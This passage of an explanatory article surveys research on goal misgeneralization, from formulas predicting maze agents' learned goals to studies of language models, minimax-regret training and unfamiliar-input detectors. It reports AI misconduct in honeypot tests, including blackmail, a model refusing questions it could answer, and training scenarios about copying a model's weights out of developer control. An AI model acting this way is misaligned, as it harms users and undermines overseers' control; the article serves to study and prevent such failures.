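Everything in front of Mᵀφ is a single number, so training on one goal moves w along one fixed direction. The movement stops when v = 1/τ. The points where φ · Mw = 1/τ form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, and Mᵀφ is perpendicular to that surface. Training to convergence therefore moves w to the nearest point on the hyperplane:

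w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Mw) / ‖Mᵀφ‖²] Mᵀφ.

A second stage starts from this point and projects it onto the second goal's hyperplane. The two-weight coin example did this with the line w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, and M generalises the factor of 3 that made the end of the level more prominent. M can also link different features, so that training on one changes the value of another.

Brown and Young fitted M, τ and a common starting value for w, 57 numbers in total, to the agents' recorded choices. The fitted τ was 0.698, so a simulated agent that trains to convergence reaches its goal about 81% of the time. The table below applies the projection formula to the fitted M, with all values starting at zero for simplicity.

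| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The second stage adds only 0.83 to reach the target of 1.43, and part of that goes to red, so the cross ends with a value of 0.36, compared with 0.97 when it comes first and alone. In the last row, the simulated agent trained most recently on red diamonds but would still choose a cross more often than a diamond of the same colour.

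### How accurate are the predictions?

The researchers measured error as the KL divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Giving all three outcomes equal probability produced an error of 0.368. The predictor's error was 0.153 on training sequences that they had left out of the fit. Fitting separate feature values directly to each agent's choices only reduced the error to 0.125, so the predictor came fairly close to the best that any sum of feature values could do.

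A harder test fitted the 57 numbers using only agents with one training stage, then predicted the behaviour of agents with two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.202 for a version that ignored the order of the two goals, 0.264 for one that ignored the first stage, and 0.378 for equal probabilities. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing which goals the agent had trained on, rather than their order.

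On the sequences used for fitting, the predictor picked the preferred object in 87.7% of comparisons, again excluding near-ties. This falls to 79.0% if only the relative chances of reaching the two objects count and the chance of reaching neither is ignored. The 79.0% is probably fairer to compare with the 89.7% for scores fitted to each agent's own choices.

All the agents had the same architecture, training algorithm and type of maze, with only one agent per training sequence. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's colour experiment, agents with identical training settings but different random seeds came to prefer different objects. Latent policy gradients make one prediction per sequence, so they can't predict differences between seeds.

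The method also requires a lot of prior information. The researchers supplied the list of features, which is easy when they drew every object themselves and much harder for photographs or text. They also estimated M from other agents' choices in the same test mazes where they wanted to predict behaviour. The method can therefore use data from one set of agents to predict how similar agents with a new training history will behave, but it does not derive that behaviour from the architecture.

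### Two kinds of hyperplane

Brown and Young's agents were convolutional ReLU networks with 4.8 million weights, so they also had linear regions with flat boundaries. Those boundaries lay in the space of possible images, which has 49,152 dimensions, one for each colour channel of each pixel.

The hyperplanes in latent policy gradients lie in a ten-dimensional space where each point represents an agent rather than an image. Each hyperplane contains all the simulated agents that pursue a particular training goal equally well, and moving towards it represents training. The equations include neither an activation function nor a distance between images, so replacing ReLU with tanh would leave them unchanged, although M might need refitting.

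One idea from the earlier theory does carry over. Training on a goal φ changes the value of another object φ′ in proportion to

φ′ · MMᵀφ.

This is the neural tangent kernel of the ten-number model. The fitted matrix MMᵀ has an entry of 8.9 for the cross with itself and 1.6 for black with itself, consistent with the cross's stronger influence on the agents. Goals in these mazes can therefore be predicted from a kernel between features, without knowing where any linear region begins or ends.

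### From mazes to language models

In their research agenda, *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* (2026), the same two researchers say their main uncertainty is whether their approach will scale to language models. Other experiments from 2026 show that earlier training also affects how language models generalise, but they have not yet produced a comparable numerical predictor.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report the closest parallel in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the second's to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable items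 in areas such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were consistent with both values, just as the CoinRun levels were consistent with both getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, and the earlier training determined which value the model learned.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, propose a simple rule for what reinforcement learning selects. Suppose a model behaves like a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has share wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. If the shares are a softmax of adjustable numbers ηᵢ, gradient ascent changes each one at the rate

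dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R),

where R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Unless all the policies earn the same, the shares of those with less than the highest reward shrink to zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger share grows faster, and the ratio between them keeps increasing. In CoinRun, going to the coin and going to the end of the level earn the same reward in training. On this account, whichever policy has a head start pulls further ahead.

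To test the rule, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on an equal mixture of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions correctly if the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused if it began with "Distribution: B". "Bob" did the opposite. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on prompts labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on prompts labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were the same. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

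The two labels differ by a single letter, so the distance between the prompts would not lead us to expect such a large change in behaviour. The rule predicted the change from the rewards alone, but only because the researchers had built both policies into the model and knew what each would do. Nobody has a list of the competing policies in a model trained in the usual way. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their construction as deliberately artificial, and they found it hard to relax several of its simplifications at once.

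*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many demonstrations of goal misgeneralization rely on very simple systems, and argues that none comes close to the severity that arguments for an AI catastrophe require. It adds that any current language model can explain why an agent should not collect keys while ignoring the chests they open. The objection about simple systems is fair, since the most accurate predictor so far concerns objects in small mazes. The ability to explain a goal is weaker evidence, because a system can represent the correct answer without acting on it. For example, Barzdukas and colleagues' model could still answer the questions it refused when the researchers began its response with the other character's name.

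### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If the training data are consistent with more than one goal, a developer can add levels where those goals lead to different behaviour. A few of these levels may not be enough, as the previous section explained.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a reason why learning might even favour the wrong goal. In Bayesian learning, solutions compete through a quantity that is approximately

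nℓ + λ log n,

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the lower total is more probable. Suppose the wrong goal has a loss 0.01 higher than the right one, but a complexity lower by 5. The wrong goal is then favoured until n reaches about 4,200, because 0.01n is smaller than 5 log n up to that point. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so this is only a suggestive model of ordinary training.

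Ordinary training maximises a policy's average return over a fixed mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax-regret training instead, which minimises the policy's regret when an adversary chooses the levels to make that regret as large as possible. Regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets.

For example, suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels, and a policy that always goes to the corner gets a return of 1 in those levels and 0 in the rest. Its average return is only 0.01 below the best possible, so ordinary training might still produce it. But if an adversary chooses only levels with the cheese elsewhere, the policy's average regret rises to 1.

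Their Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on every mix of levels. The policy observes the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret everywhere. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has an average regret of at most ε on any mix the adversary could choose, including the one the agent meets after training.

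The corresponding theorem about ordinary training shows only that a policy with the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal, not that training will find it. Theorem 2 covers every nearly optimal policy, but it relies on the strong assumptions that the adversary has access to the distinguishing levels and that the reward there is correct. If the adversary is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion to its shortfall. If the agent cannot observe the whole level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount too.

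The experiments compared ordinary training with two approximations to the adversary. The simpler one, robust prioritised level replay, samples levels from the training mix and estimates the agent's regret on each. It stores the levels with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

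Besides the two cheese tasks, the researchers used a maze in which the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and an agent that had learned to value keys for their own sake wasted time on the extra ones. As in the corner task, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid the failure. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less.

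The adversary has to estimate regret, which requires the best possible return in each level. One version computed this exactly with an algorithm written for the task. Combined with ACCEL, it prevented most of the failure in all three tasks, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The other version used the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. If the best possible return is 3 but the agent has never earned more than 1, its estimated regret is zero whenever it earns 1. The key-and-chest task has this problem because an agent rarely opens the few chests by chance. ACCEL with estimated returns did worse there than ordinary training.

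The adversary also can't choose levels it never encounters. All the practical methods eventually failed as distinguishing levels became rarer. When there were none, ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its random changes could create some. For real environments, someone would have to build a generator that can produce the relevant situations, possibly without knowing which ones they are.

### Broadening the training data

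*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes covering more situations without an adversary, by training language models on a wider range of decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the model's weights out of the developer's control, and on each decision in many different contexts. It compares the training data to an island. Some new situations are like a lake, surrounded by training examples, some are like a bay, outside the data in only one respect, and some are far out at sea. A coin halfway along a level doesn't quite fit the lake or the bay, because each feature is familiar and only the combination is new.

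The proposal allows for only a small proportion of these broader examples, to keep the cost down. That may be too few, because ordinary training failed in the grid-world experiments when distinguishing levels were too rare. According to the proposal, such training could also backfire, because a capable model might reject what the new examples teach about its goals if most of its other training rewards something different.

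In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from "honeypot" tests of Anthropic's language models. In these tests, a model acting as an agent could advance its assigned goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmail. They attribute Claude Sonnet 4's failures largely to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use.

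Training on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the model behaved well, reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, was much less similar to the test. With 3 million tokens, it matched the result of 85 million tokens of honeypot scenarios and led to better behaviour on a broader assessment.

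How closely the data resembled the test was therefore a poor guide to whether it would help. The content of the responses mattered more than the choice of situations. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote the responses to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

A separate experiment better isolated the effect of variety. The team kept the users' requests the same but added tool descriptions and more varied instructions. Although the tools were never useful for the requests, behaviour on the honeypots improved faster during training. The effect was small but significant. These results support broader coverage, but they measure whether a model behaves badly in a limited set of tests and do not identify the goal it has learned.

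### Stopping when the input looks unfamiliar

Developers can't anticipate every situation, so another proposal is to let an agent act only on familiar inputs. A detector scores how unusual each input is, and the agent stops or asks for help if the score exceeds a threshold. Developers can use this method without knowing which goal the agent has learned.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. They trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then let it hand over single decisions to an expert, another agent trained with the coin in random places. In one set of experiments, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities were unusually uncertain. It collected more coins than it did without help, but it mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely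 when it came across the coin in the middle of the level.

The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a neural network that detects unusual inputs. It did only slightly better than the measures of uncertainty when applied to the images, and better still when applied to the agent's last hidden layer. But the requests for help from this second version did not correlate with the appearance of the misplaced coin. Asking for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, worked about as well as this version and clearly better than the measures of uncertainty. The benefit therefore came from the expert's advice, not from detecting the unfamiliar situation.

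To find out what information was available, Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems in the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The system that received the image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The system that received the agent's last hidden layer asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

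This conclusion may go too far, since a layer can contain information that the system never learns to use. Training a classifier to read the coin's position from the agent's activations would be a more direct test. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied did track the cheese, even outside its training area. The two agents may differ because the cheese moved around within that area during training, so the maze agent had to know where it was to find it. The CoinRun agent could always find the coin by running to the wall.

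A detector that does register the coin can still miss that it has moved. Suppose 200 entries of the input describe the background, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An ordinary new level then differs from a typical training level in about 100 entries, with a standard deviation of about 7. Moving the coin changes two more, which is small compared with this harmless variation. A threshold on the number of differing entries that stops the agent in 5% of ordinary levels therefore stops it in only about 9% of levels with a misplaced coin.

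A more sophisticated detector could flag unusual combinations of features, but most of those combinations would have no bearing on the goal. A set of 1,000 features contains 499,500 pairs, and a complex environment will keep producing pairs that never occurred in training. An agent that stopped at each one would hardly be usable. Picking out the pair that matters requires the information that the coin earns the reward and the wall does not, which the training data did not establish.

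The confidence corrections for classifiers have the same limitation when they respond only to distance from the data. Stopping is also safe only where inaction is harmless or help arrives in time, which might be true for a factory robot but not for a car on a motorway. Even then, stopping does not correct the agent's goal. Someone still has to notice that the agent was heading for the wrong place and add that situation, with the correct reward, to its training.
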